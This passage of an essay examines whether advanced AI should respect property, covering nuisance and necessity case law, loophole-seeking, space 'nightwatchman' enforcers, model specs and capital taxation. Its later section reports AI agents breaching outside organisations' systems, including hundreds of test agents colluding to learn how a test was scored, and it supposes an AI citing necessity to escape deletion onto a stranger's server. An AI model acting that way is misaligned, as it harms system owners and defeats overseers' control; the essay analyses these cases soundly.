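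Small effects add up, so a rule that ignored them as a compromise could still permit large losses. If the rule ignored anything that reduced a neighbour's harvest by less than 1 percent, fifty plants that each reduced it by 0.9 percent would together reduce it by 45 percent, even though every AI had complied. The AIs could instead share a total allowance, but someone would have to set the total and divide it, much as the beaver boss at Chisasibi decides how many animals each trapper may take.

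### What counts as interference

Courts have disagreed about whether a landowner may shade a neighbour's property. In 1959 a Florida appeal court let the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach build an extension that shaded the pool of the hotel next door, because the law gave the neighbour no right to sunlight. In 1982 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let the owner of a solar-heated house sue a neighbour whose new house would shade his collectors. An AI would have to know which state the field was in, because it couldn't work out the answer from the idea of ownership alone.

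Many disputes of this kind depend on whether the interference was reasonable. This test is flexible but risky for AI. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes research showing that when jurors decide whether leaving out a precaution was negligent, they give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. Language models do the same. If AIs built most solar plants, their habits would become the common practice. An AI that saw no other plant spraying its roads to keep down dust might conclude that spraying was unnecessary.

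Designers could avoid this by having people set a limit for each kind of harm, measured by what the owner loses. People would have to keep updating the limits as new technologies created new harms. The limits would also fit unusual owners badly, since dust that most neighbours would barely notice could be serious for someone with asthma.

### Whose law, and which owner

Assadi observes that property in the Roman Republic differed from property in Song China, eighteenth-century Britain or modern America. An AI deciding who owns a field can usually follow the law of the place where the field lies. It can't settle the question this way where two governments claim the same place, and Hernandez Delgado lists conflicting legal regimes among the reasons law may be a less stable guide than it seems.

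Designers could require the AI to respect any claim that either government recognised. It would then need both registered owners' consent before building anything, which is cautious but workable. However, a hostile government could stop the AI's work anywhere in the world by declaring itself the owner of the site. Designers could prevent this by counting only the claims of whichever government controls the territory, but the AI would then recognise a different owner of the field as soon as an army took it.

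Some land, like the hunting areas at Chisasibi, has rules but no owner in the usual sense. An AI that looked only for a registered owner would treat it as empty.

An AI also needs a way to interpret the law it follows. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI relying on its own reasoning might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and destabilise the legal order by acting on them. It might, for example, find a flaw in a deed from 1870 and decide that half the titles in a county were void. Predicting how a court would rule avoids this, since a court would probably protect the present owners. But some legal limits on governments almost never come before a court, so there would be no ruling to predict.

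### Things nobody owns

Bruns's AI can use only what someone gives it, so it could never mine an asteroid, which nobody owns. Adding an exception for unowned things would allow far too much. People own only part of one planet, which receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI could respect every title and still claim everything else. For example, it could put solar collectors between the Earth and the Sun, which would block sunlight from every garden in the world without touching anything that anyone owns.

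*How to make the future better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system as one reason space governance could be important.

Designers could let an AI claim such things only with permission from a public authority, but this requires an authority that other countries recognise. They could also let it use unowned things if it left enough for others, as Locke required, though the AI would then have to guess what people will want centuries from now. Temporary licences seem safer than either kind of permanent claim, because people can let a mistaken licence expire, whereas cancelling a permanent title would break the rule to respect property. How to share these resources fairly is a separate question.

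### When the AI can persuade anyone

Almost any version of the rule would let an AI use the woman's land if she consented. Ordinarily, lies and threats make consent invalid. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that if a lawless AI draws someone into a bad contract, that person should be able to cancel it. This would help the woman if she discovered the problem while the AI could still return her property, but not after it had replaced her house with panels.

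A sufficiently persuasive AI could get her to sell without lying, by mentioning only the facts that favoured selling or by making its offer on an evening when she was worried about money. According to the workshop report, the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices cover "purposefully manipulative techniques" even when no human intended the manipulation. But someone still has to define where persuasion becomes manipulation.

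Even weak persuasion can succeed through repetition. If the woman had a 1 percent chance of agreeing each time the AI asked, and it asked every day, she would have about a 97 percent chance of agreeing at least once within a year. One yes after hundreds of refusals is poor evidence of what she wants, so the rule would have to limit how often an AI may ask.

It could also require a waiting period, during which she could change her mind and the AI could make no irreversible changes. An independent adviser would help too. Participants at the workshop overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, which require an adviser to put the client's interests first. Those duties would suit her own AI adviser, but an AI trying to buy her plot could hardly perform them unless it would argue against its own offer. All these protections would slow sales she wanted,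 and a strict waiting period could make her lose a buyer.

### When the law changes

An AI could follow property law as it stood when its builders trained it. It would then refuse to take the woman's house even if a later vote allowed it, but it would also keep honouring kinds of property that people had since abolished. If it followed current law instead, it would have a reason to get the law changed. The AI in the next field, for example, might find it easier to persuade the council to rezone her garden than to persuade her to sell.

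O'Keefe and colleagues face a similar problem when they consider an AI that predicts court decisions. They wouldn't let it rely on bribery, or on persuading the president to pardon it, since a pardon doesn't show that the conduct was legal. Federal judges work under a similar limit when they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule.

This reasoning is less helpful for legislation, because persuading legislators is a lawful way to change the law. Designers could forbid an AI to seek changes that would help its own projects, but it would still influence legislators who asked it to explain a bill. Designers could also tell it to disregard any law that wouldn't have passed without AI influence. But if AIs helped to draft nearly every bill, nobody could tell which laws those were, and an AI might find a reason to disregard any law it disliked.

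A more modest remedy is for AIs to keep honouring the old title when a new law takes away someone's property, until a court has reviewed the change. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of district judges should be the first to hear disputes about the law that governs AIs, so that no single judge could change the behaviour of all of them. Waiting for review would delay good reforms as well as bad ones, and it wouldn't help if AIs had persuaded the judges too.

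### A boat in a storm

A property rule also has to deal with emergencies. According to a claim that reached the Supreme Court of Vermont, a sudden storm in November 1904 caught a man named Ploof and his wife and two children on Lake Champlain. He tied his sloop to a private dock on an island, and the dock owner's servant untied it. The storm drove the sloop ashore, destroying it and injuring the family.

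Munson (1908), in *Ploof v. Putnam*, wrote for the court that necessity can justify entering someone else's land in a way that would otherwise be trespass, especially when lives are at stake. The court decided only whether the claim could proceed, not whether the facts were true. Munson relied on a long line of older cases, under which a traveller who finds the road suddenly blocked may cross the land beside it, and a man whose life is in danger may run through a stranger's property to escape his attacker.

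A year after Ploof's storm, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading in Duluth when the wind reached fifty miles an hour. No tug would tow it away, so the crew kept it tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore out. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) agreed that the crew had acted prudently but upheld an award of $500 to the dock's owners, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. The court compared the shipowner to a starving man who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can.

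The two cases together suggest that a person in danger may use someone else's dock but must pay for the damage. But in an old English case that Munson cited, a passenger on a barge threw another passenger's casket overboard to save everyone from drowning and owed nothing for it. Two of the Minnesota judges dissented, arguing that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it accepts the risk of storm damage.

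The rule should require AIs to tolerate emergency use of the property they guard, and this part of the exception is easy to recommend. An AI managing the dock on Lake Champlain, for example, should leave the sloop tied up. If the rule made AIs remove every trespasser, the AI would have to untie the sloop, as the servant did.

It is harder to say when an AI itself may use someone else's property. An AI steering a boat with a family aboard should surely be allowed to tie up at the nearest dock in a storm. But an AI that expected its developer to delete it might use the same reasoning to justify taking refuge on a stranger's server. The legal doctrine protects goods as well as lives, so wording copied from these cases might allow this. Builders would have to specify that the exception protects people and not the AI's own survival or projects.

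The duty to pay raises another problem, because the AIs that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would own nothing. Hernandez Delgado points out that Spanish investment funds can be sued and fined without being legal persons, and suggests attaching a similar pool of assets to an AI, such as a computing budget held in escrow. This would compensate the dock's owner but do little to restrain an AI with a large budget, which might willingly pay $500 to protect a project worth $1 billion. If necessity covered every case where the gain exceeded the damage, owners would lose the right to refuse and keep only a right to payment, which could not replace the grandmother's urn.

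A more capable AI should face fewer real emergencies, because it can foresee and avoid more of them. The Minnesota court said that the people in charge of the ship did not have to use "the highest human intelligence", only ordinary prudence. But an AI that could predict the storm days in advance would have had time to move the ship. People should therefore be suspicious of a capable AI that often claims the exception.

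The cases also show that the sailor usually judges necessity during the storm, and a court checks his decision afterwards. Putnam, the dock's owner, objected that Ploof hadn't ruled out a natural mooring that would have been just as safe, and Munson left that question for later proof. Checking afterwards works tolerably well when a mistake damages one dock, but thousands of copies of an AI could make the same mistake before a court heard the first case. Requiring human permission in advance would prevent that, but it would leave the family on the lake while the AI waited for an answer.

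A reasonable compromise would let an AI act alone when someone's life was in immediate danger and the likely damage was small enough for money to repair. The AI would have to report what it had done straight away, and a court could review the decision. Actions likely to do more damage would need an official's approval. The limit on damage would reduce what a liar could gain by inventing an emergency. But the need for approval would mean that people sometimes died while an AI waited for permission to do something a court would later have called justified.

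### The letter and the purpose

A rule's letter (what its words allow) can differ widely from its purpose (what its makers wanted it to achieve), as Bruns's other proposal shows. He wanted an AI never to cause more than a small reduction in the information needed to describe the universe, because killing people or destroying ecosystems would reduce it. A reader objected that most of this information concerns the arrangement of molecules, so burning things increases it and covering the universe with paperclips would reduce it only slightly.

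People also exploit gaps between a rule's wording and its purpose, but an AI that searches for the best plan would find many more of them. Suppose one plan in ten thousand satisfies the wording of a property rule but defeats its purpose. A builder who considers ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. An AI that considers a million will find about a hundred, and it will choose one of them if that plan scores higher than the plans that serve the rule's purpose.

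The AI will often choose the nearest unblocked strategy that Hernandez Delgado warns of. An AI forbidden to take the woman's garden might buy every plot around it, close the private lane to the road and wait for her to sell. Hernandez Delgado connects this tendency to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

One remedy is to amend the rule whenever someone finds a loophole, as legislatures do with tax law. That is acceptable if the first use of each loophole does little harm, but an amendment wouldn't restore a house that had already been demolished.

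Another option is to have the AI apply the rule's purpose. The workshop report raises the question of whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who gives priority to a statute's words, or a purposivist, who gives priority to its aims. A purposivist AI could decide not to close the lane, but it could also decide that the point of the woman's title was to keep her housed and that a good flat elsewhere would do just as well. Designers could prevent this by letting the AI use the rule's purpose only to add to what the wording forbids. The AI would then refuse some harmless projects because it had misunderstood the purpose, but those mistakes would usually do less harm than taking someone's home.

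Designers could also restrict the AI's search to methods that competent human builders already use. The AI would then find fewer loopholes, but also fewer inventions, which are much of the reason for using a very capable AI. If designers instead required human approval for unusual plans, they would keep more of the inventions, as long as the reviewers understood the plans and the AI didn't talk them into approving bad ones.

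### Respecting property and enforcing it

An AI can follow all these rules and still let a thief carry away the woman's chairs. To enforce property rights, it would have to stop him, so it would need to know what other people are doing and be strong enough to overpower them. It may also have to enter land or disable machines that belong to someone else, so an enforcer can't obey Bruns's rule.

Enforcement also needs limits. An AI whose goal was to prevent as many thefts as possible might put a camera in every room or lock up people who seemed likely to steal. The law defines police powers, and superiors can overrule officers. An AI that enforced property rights would need similar limits.

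Milder forms of enforcement require no force. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could use AI agents that refuse to deal with any agent that can't show it follows the law. They also raise the possibility of chips that would run only certified agents. Whoever issued the certificates would gain a lot of power, and an AI that had its own chip factories and didn't need to trade could ignore both measures.

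### An enforcer on every space probe

Forethought argues that enforcement would be especially difficult in space because of the distances. If someone conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences. An enforcer would have to be present already and prevent violations.

The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sets out a separate proposal with a similar name. Its author later learned that Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering something very similar in 2022.

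In Forethought's version, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that protects people and their property but provides no other services. The nightwatchman would remain strong enough to defeat anyone in the probe's colony, and would watch for new industry or new AIs that could threaten its position. It would stop colonists from seizing others' resources, creating suffering on an enormous scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would block any new probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman or that broke rules against wasteful racing. Colonists could ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, and it might also collect taxes for public goods. The colonists would govern themselves in other matters.

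Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be completely reliable because there would be so many of them. It imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, for a total of at least 10<sup>15</sup> systems. If each nightwatchman had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, about a thousand would still fail.

The proposal acknowledges several serious drawbacks. It could lock in a bad code for a very long time. An overly broad code could block moral and social progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous colonists evade or rewrite it. The proposal would therefore delay any final version until people had reflected carefully, and would let legitimate authorities send updates. Allowing updates leaves the nightwatchmen with the problem of AIs that influence changes in the law.

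If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one flaw could affect every colony at once. Using several designs would reduce this risk but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. If each design independently had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, using ten would raise the chance of at least one such flaw to nearly 10 percent. Ten designs still seem better for protecting property, since a failure would affect only some colonies. They could be worse for preventing the destruction of the universe, because a single failure might be enough to destroy it.

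The nightwatchmen would also have to watch people closely, perhaps by monitoring every large industrial facility and auditing how colonists used their computers. Forethought accepts that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy, and suggests less intrusive checks for minor offences such as tax evasion. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but they could then no longer prevent extreme suffering.

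Forethought thinks nobody should trust a present-day government with such powers, because a system built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably do only what their instructions specify. Forethought would "probably oppose" a nightwatchman without strong guarantees that it would enforce only its narrow code.

Such a guarantee would depend on how well the code defined its terms. A reader's comment on *AI 2040* quotes the supplement as saying that advanced AI might need to reflect at length to work out the exact bounds of torture and slavery. Property would be just as hard to define if the code covered shade, dust and persuasion, but much easier if it banned only gross violations, such as seizing an inhabited star system, and left disputes between neighbours to the colony's own courts.

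## Do present AI systems respect what belongs to others?

OpenAI and Anthropic's models edit files, spend money and log in to accounts for users, so the companies have already had to write rules about what the models may touch. These rules are much less sweeping than Bruns's, and the models don't always follow them. In 2026, some models broke into the computers of organisations that hadn't given permission.

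### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers (customers who build products on the models) can change many of the lower rules but cannot override the "root" rules. The spec protects property mainly through root rules on other subjects. Models must avoid violating laws, a rule that would stop them from emptying the woman's brokerage account. They may accumulate computing power, data, login details or other resources only to carry out instructions, not as a goal of their own.

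On a long task, a model must also keep to limits agreed with the user, such as a budget and a deadline. Hacking and acquiring resources are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". OpenAI added its principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, which compare a model to a consultant whose client has agreed on the scope of the work.

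The person who authorises the work may not own what it affects. A company can sensibly ask a model to break into the company's own network to find weaknesses. If a user asked the model to break into a neighbour's network, that request would also be explicit authorisation, and only the rule against violating laws would protect the neighbour.

A separate root rule requires models to respect creators and their intellectual property rights. In one example, a developer tells a model acting as a library assistant to give out any book in full. When a user asks for a story about four clever bunnies, the model should still refuse and offer a summary. Intellectual property therefore gets more explicit protection than physical property, presumably because chatbots could copy books long before they could affect physical objects.

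This document protects property through several rules of differing strength. Some, such as those on copyright and obeying the law, are as close to absolute as OpenAI's rules get, while others depend on what someone has authorised. The document gives a fairly clear answer about the warehouse of medicine. A model should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone has told it to, so it shouldn't open the warehouse on its own initiative. If a user told it to, the rule against violating laws would usually still apply. Such a model is closer to the law-following agent that O'Keefe and colleagues propose than to an AI that weighs a thousand lives against one man's ownership.

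OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Respect for property isn't one of them, though taking someone's house would plainly conflict at least with harm minimisation.

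A change to the rule on side effects could matter to owners. In the 2025 version, a root rule told models to limit side effects and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption, including to people who aren't users. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. Users and developers could explicitly override user-level principles in the 2025 version. If they still can, a user may tell a model to ignore side effects. That is reasonable when the model is deleting the user's own old emails, but less so when the side effects fall on a neighbour, who would then depend on the rules about law and harm.

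The change may make little difference in practice. Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions philosophically and practically similar in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

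### One principle among 56

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In the original method, a model writes an answer, a copy of the model criticises the answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises it. Later, a model picks which of two answers better fits a randomly chosen principle, and Anthropic uses these choices for further training.

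*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023. One requires respect for "everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights, and rights of association". Property is one of six items in that rule, and if all 56 rules were equally likely to be chosen, about one criticism in 56 would consider property. The original principles only helped a model choose the better of two answers, so none was an absolute prohibition. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2026 constitution, so the 2023 wording may no longer guide Claude.

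A study by He and colleagues tested whether different models interpret the same rule in the same way. They sampled 5,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot, and had five openly available models judge whether the chatbot had complied with a given rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The judges disagreed more than 85 percent of the time on two rules, one about universal equality and one about wanting only to benefit humanity.

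Telling the judges how to interpret a rule usually reduced their disagreement. He and colleagues wrote twelve interpretive strategies based on those that lawyers use, including a narrow, textualist reading and a broad, purposivist one, and tested them on the five rules that had divided the judges most. For all five rules, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no strategy. The benefit varied, and only a few strategies helped with the rule about benefiting humanity.

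A second experiment tried to reduce disagreement by rewording the rules, including the property rule. A single judge model applied each rule using all twelve strategies, and the property rule was among the five on which its verdicts varied most. He and colleagues measured the variation by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. The property rule averaged 0.345. Another model then proposed new wordings, and the experiment selected those that reduced disagreement without changing the text too much or shifting its meaning. In the chosen version, a response "must not infringe upon" people's property rights and the rule's other items, instead of having to "respect" them. Average entropy fell by 72 percent, to 0.096.

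If every disagreement were one dissenting verdict out of twelve (an entropy of about 0.41), these figures would mean that a dissenter appeared in about five out of six conversations before the change and in fewer than one out of four afterwards.

The new wording may have achieved some of this by imposing a narrower duty, because a judge could read a duty to "respect" property as including a duty to stop thieves. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but they could have missed a difference that matters only when someone else is stealing. He and his colleagues also acknowledge that a rule may produce consistent judgements without matching what its writers intended.

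It is also unclear how much of the disagreement was about property, because the same rule covers privacy, reputation and family. The judges assessed conversations, in which a chatbot seldom has a chance to take anything. A model that can recognise a violation in an answer it is judging might still commit one while carrying out a task.

### Agents in other people's computers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

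Katja Grace argued that plotters would find it hard to recruit a majority in secret, but about 58 percent of the agents took part in this case. These agents owned nothing and had made no commitment to protect anyone's property, so the case isn't a fair test of her argument. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a large group of AIs will police itself without such a commitment.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

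The UK government's AI Security Institute has since measured similar behaviour in a simulation, which The Next Web (2026) described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

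These percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect ability as well as willingness and don't show that Astra cares less about other people's systems than Sol does. The same percentages would result if both models attempted the attack in 30 percent of runs, with Astra succeeding almost every time and Sol about one time in five. The figures also don't measure how often the released version would do this, because it has safeguards that the tested version lacked. They are better evidence of what the model does when nothing external stops it, which is what matters for a rule meant to hold without supervision.

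### Mistake or disregard?

An agent can enter a system without permission because it doesn't care who owns the system, or because it wrongly believes it has permission. The Anthropic cases could be mostly of the second kind. Someone had set up the tests badly, and an agent told to break into a practice target may not have known that the target was real. A locksmith sent to the wrong address may likewise break a stranger's lock without any contempt for her property.

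An agent's belief that its target is imaginary is only a limited excuse. The agent might find signs that a system belongs to someone outside the test, and a careful agent would then stop. The 2025 Model Spec also tells OpenAI's models to act as if side effects will be real, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. An OpenAI agent that attacked outsiders because it thought they were imaginary would still be breaking its developer's rules. Anthropic's models don't work under that document, but the reason for the rule applies to them too, since an agent that wrongly assumes it is in a simulation harms someone real.

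If METR is right about its purpose, the Hugging Face case is harder to explain as a mistake about permission. Finding out how a test is scored helps a system do well on it, and Hugging Face's systems were apparently a means to that end. CNA treats the case as an example of advanced models breaking rules while pursuing goals people gave them. An AI might similarly take the woman's plot because it was a good place for solar panels, not because it wanted to own land.

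It is hard to estimate from these incidents how often AI agents violate property rights. Companies disclose break-ins, but they don't usually count the times an agent could have broken in but didn't. The tests were also designed to measure how well models could hack, so the agents were already looking for ways into computers. An agent doing someone's accounts might almost never try to break in.

Breaking into a computer violates the owner's right to exclude people, but like copying a song, it can leave her with everything she had before. An agent that breaks into a computer might still refuse to move money out of an account, and one that never hacks might persuade an owner to sell for far too little. We also can't infer from any of these cases how an AI would treat a person's legal title to property after a legislature had changed the law.

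### Testing respect for ownership

A direct test would give an agent a task that it could do more easily by using something that belonged to someone else, such as money in an account, a reserved block of computing time, or a tool in a simulated workshop. Testers would vary only whether the owner had agreed to its use, and would make that fact easy to find. The agent should also have a slower way to finish the task without the owner's property, so that testers could see whether the agent would choose that way when the owner had not agreed.

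They would need to run both versions, because an agent that never touches anything would otherwise get a perfect score. These invented results show three agents that a good test should tell apart:

| Agent | Uses the thing when the owner has agreed | Uses it when the owner has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | 6% | 5% |
| Indifferent to ownership | 95% | 94% |
| Respects ownership | 95% | 5% |

The timid agent and the one that respects ownership take things without permission equally often, but only the second responds to what the owner wants. Testers could then change the owner from a person to a company or another AI, or have the user order the agent to take the thing. They could also include cases where the law permits something the owner forbids, such as when a storm gives a boat's crew a legal right to use a private dock. This would distinguish an agent that follows the law, which would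 use the dock, from one that always defers to owners.

Testers would also have to decide what counts as a violation. Kolt and colleagues note that AI safety laws in California and New York refer to models doing things that would be crimes, including theft, if a human did them. That standard is clear for taking money from an account but not for casting shade on someone's garden. Kolt and colleagues also list property law among the bodies of law that AIs could be built to follow, and call for testing legal compliance in realistic settings.

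Some existing tests come fairly close to measuring whether AI systems respect ownership. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes adversarial simulations that check whether agents comply with the EU's AI Act and its data-protection law. A second study used scenarios that each involved something the models' own makers prohibit. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did the prohibited thing in 2 percent of runs, the lowest rate, and xAI's Grok 4.3 did it in 79 percent, the highest. Nine of the sixteen models did it in most runs. Adversarial scenarios probably exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary work, but the wide range suggests that we can't predict whether a model will follow a rule just from knowing that its developer wrote one.

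None of these studies tests respect for ownership separately from privacy, computer security or other legal duties, and there may be no study that does.

Such a test would need many runs to rule out rare violations. If an agent took nothing without permission in 3,000 independent runs, testers could be about 95 percent confident that its true violation rate was below one in a thousand. An agent with a million such opportunities a day could still commit nearly a thousand violations.

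Testing what an AI does when nobody can punish it would be harder still. Testers can tell an agent that no one is watching, but Kolt and colleagues note that models sometimes recognise safety tests. An agent that behaved well might have respected the owner's wishes, or it might have guessed that the owner was invented for a test.

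## If property rights survive, who should own the new wealth?

An AI that passed every test of respect for ownership would protect whatever distribution of property it found. Suppose the woman with the house and the shares has a neighbour who used to own as many shares as she does. He sold them to pay for an operation, a month before machines took over most work. He could have earned the money back in the old economy, but now nobody needs his labour, so he may never own shares again, while hers keep gaining value.

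### Why inequality might grow without limit

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something interrupts it, such as a war or a spendthrift heir. Rich people save more than poor people and earn higher returns on what they save. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated future.

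So far, capital accumulation has partly corrected the inequality it caused, because more machines meant lower returns for their owners and higher wages for workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not readily replace labour in the American economy.

Full automation would end this correction, because a new robot wouldn't need a worker. Nearly all income would then come from owning things, and ownership is much more unequal than pay. Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that income inequality might settle at about 0.95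 after full automation if everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate, and no one suffered sudden losses. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would keep rising if some owners kept saving more or earning higher returns. Great fortunes have often ended when an heir squandered them, but his descendants could still work for a living. In an automated economy they couldn't, so Trammell and Patel expect more families to put their wealth in trusts that heirs can't spend quickly. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machinery for workers who have too little of it.

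In their essay, Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows if Piketty's model holds in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. They make no claim about when AI will create such an economy, and they don't argue that human property rights will survive. Their conclusion depends on property rights surviving, though they could have stated this condition more plainly. Some critics have read the essay as a forecast that those rights will survive. *On Owning Galaxies* lists Patel among the people who believe this, and Ben Thompson, replying in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, thought it odd that such capable AI would still obey today's property laws.

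### The taxes they propose

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They expect redistribution to become easier to justify, because people would no longer need high pay to motivate them to work hard. But the tax would discourage saving, and in an economy that grows by building more machines, less saving means permanently slower growth.

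Suppose machines return 30 percent a year and their owners reinvest 80 percent of that, so the economy grows by 24 percent a year. If a tax reduced reinvestment to 70 percent, growth would fall to 21 percent. After 30 years the taxed economy would be about 300 times its original size, and the untaxed one about 630 times. The people who received the tax revenue would probably accept the slower growth in exchange.

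Owners could also invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If he puts all his new investment in the other, he will have twice as much there after about a decade at a 5 percent return, but after only a year at a 100 percent return. A country that refused to join a global tax could therefore attract so much capital that it soon outgrew the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

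One proposal is to tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer, so taxing inheritances reduces saving less than other capital taxes do. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people in such an advanced world might not die, and that AIs certainly need not die. He also thinks another suggestion, a minimum rate of spending for the rich, would make owners waste resources on an enormous scale.

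Governments could tax consumption instead. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would do less harm to growth, but it would leave the ownership of machines as concentrated as before. They want to spread ownership because it brings power. In their view, that power is presumably the main reason to keep private property once machines do everything. Otherwise the state could own all the capital and share the income. This wouldn't require central planning, because competing AI entrepreneurs could still run the businesses.

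Private ownership would protect people from a single owner who controls everything, a purpose for property that Hume didn't consider. But it can't do this if a few families own nearly everything, so this argument for keeping private property is also an argument for limiting how much anyone owns.

### Would a tax on capital hurt workers?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme. Capital's share of income could rise from 30 percent to 70 percent and then stop. To approach 100 percent, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep accumulating forever without its return falling below what savers require. Shortages of land or energy could prevent that. Rapid progress could too, because it makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors need a higher return to make up for the loss.

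Albrecht argues that taxing capital hurts people while they still have jobs. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn at least 5 percent after tax. If a tax takes half of all income from capital, a new machine has to earn 10 percent before anyone will pay for it. Firms will build fewer machines, so each worker will produce and earn less.

A textbook model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose output per worker is *k*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *k* is capital per worker and *a* is capital's share of income, and workers own no capital but receive all the revenue from a 50 percent tax on capital income. The tax eventually makes workers about 10 percent poorer if *a* is 0.3 and about 57 percent poorer if *a* is 0.7. This supports Albrecht's claim that the features of AI that worry Trammell and Patel also make taxing capital more harmful to workers.

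The model assumes that nobody supplies savings below a fixed return. It also describes the distant future, whereas the revenue starts arriving immediately, and it leaves out people like the neighbour, who has no wage to lose and would gain from any payment. A smaller tax does much less damage. At 5 percent, workers lose about 1 percent even when *a* is 0.7. Albrecht gives a good reason not to tax capital heavily too early, but his argument weakens as wages disappear.

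### When unequal wealth matters

Mowshowitz doubts that inequality would be a problem in itself. He would gladly live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and he and his family were free from ageing and death. "What exactly are you going to do with the Andromeda galaxy?" he asks. He still thinks people whose labour has no value will need some redistribution or charity to survive, but he expects a very small tax to pay for it.

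The arithmetic supports him. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, a tax of 0.1 percent of output would raise about as much as the whole world now produces, roughly $115 trillion a year, or about $14,000 for each person now alive. Income from natural resources could provide far more. Trammell and Patel put it at about 5 percent of total income, and 5 percent of the larger economy would be fifty times what the world now produces. In *AI 2040*, output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s and governments pay a "Citizen's Dividend". In an economy of that size, raising $115 trillion a year would take a tax of about 0.5 percent.

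The tax would still leave the owners with 99.9 percent of output, so it would barely reduce inequality. It also wouldn't protect people from rising land prices. The neighbour could have nearly any manufactured good he wanted and still lose his home to someone who outbid him for the plot.

The objection Mowshowitz takes seriously is that wealth becomes political power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who fears that rich people will influence elections, pay for pardons and buy news media. A dividend that keeps the neighbour comfortable depends on a government that can collect the tax, and the people who pay that tax would have a reason and the means to abolish it.

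Trammell and Patel reply that people who aren't useful can still have power if they are able to cause destruction. They hope societies can find a way to give everyone enough of this power to demand a say in the law, but not enough to ruin the world. I think this is the weakest part of their essay.

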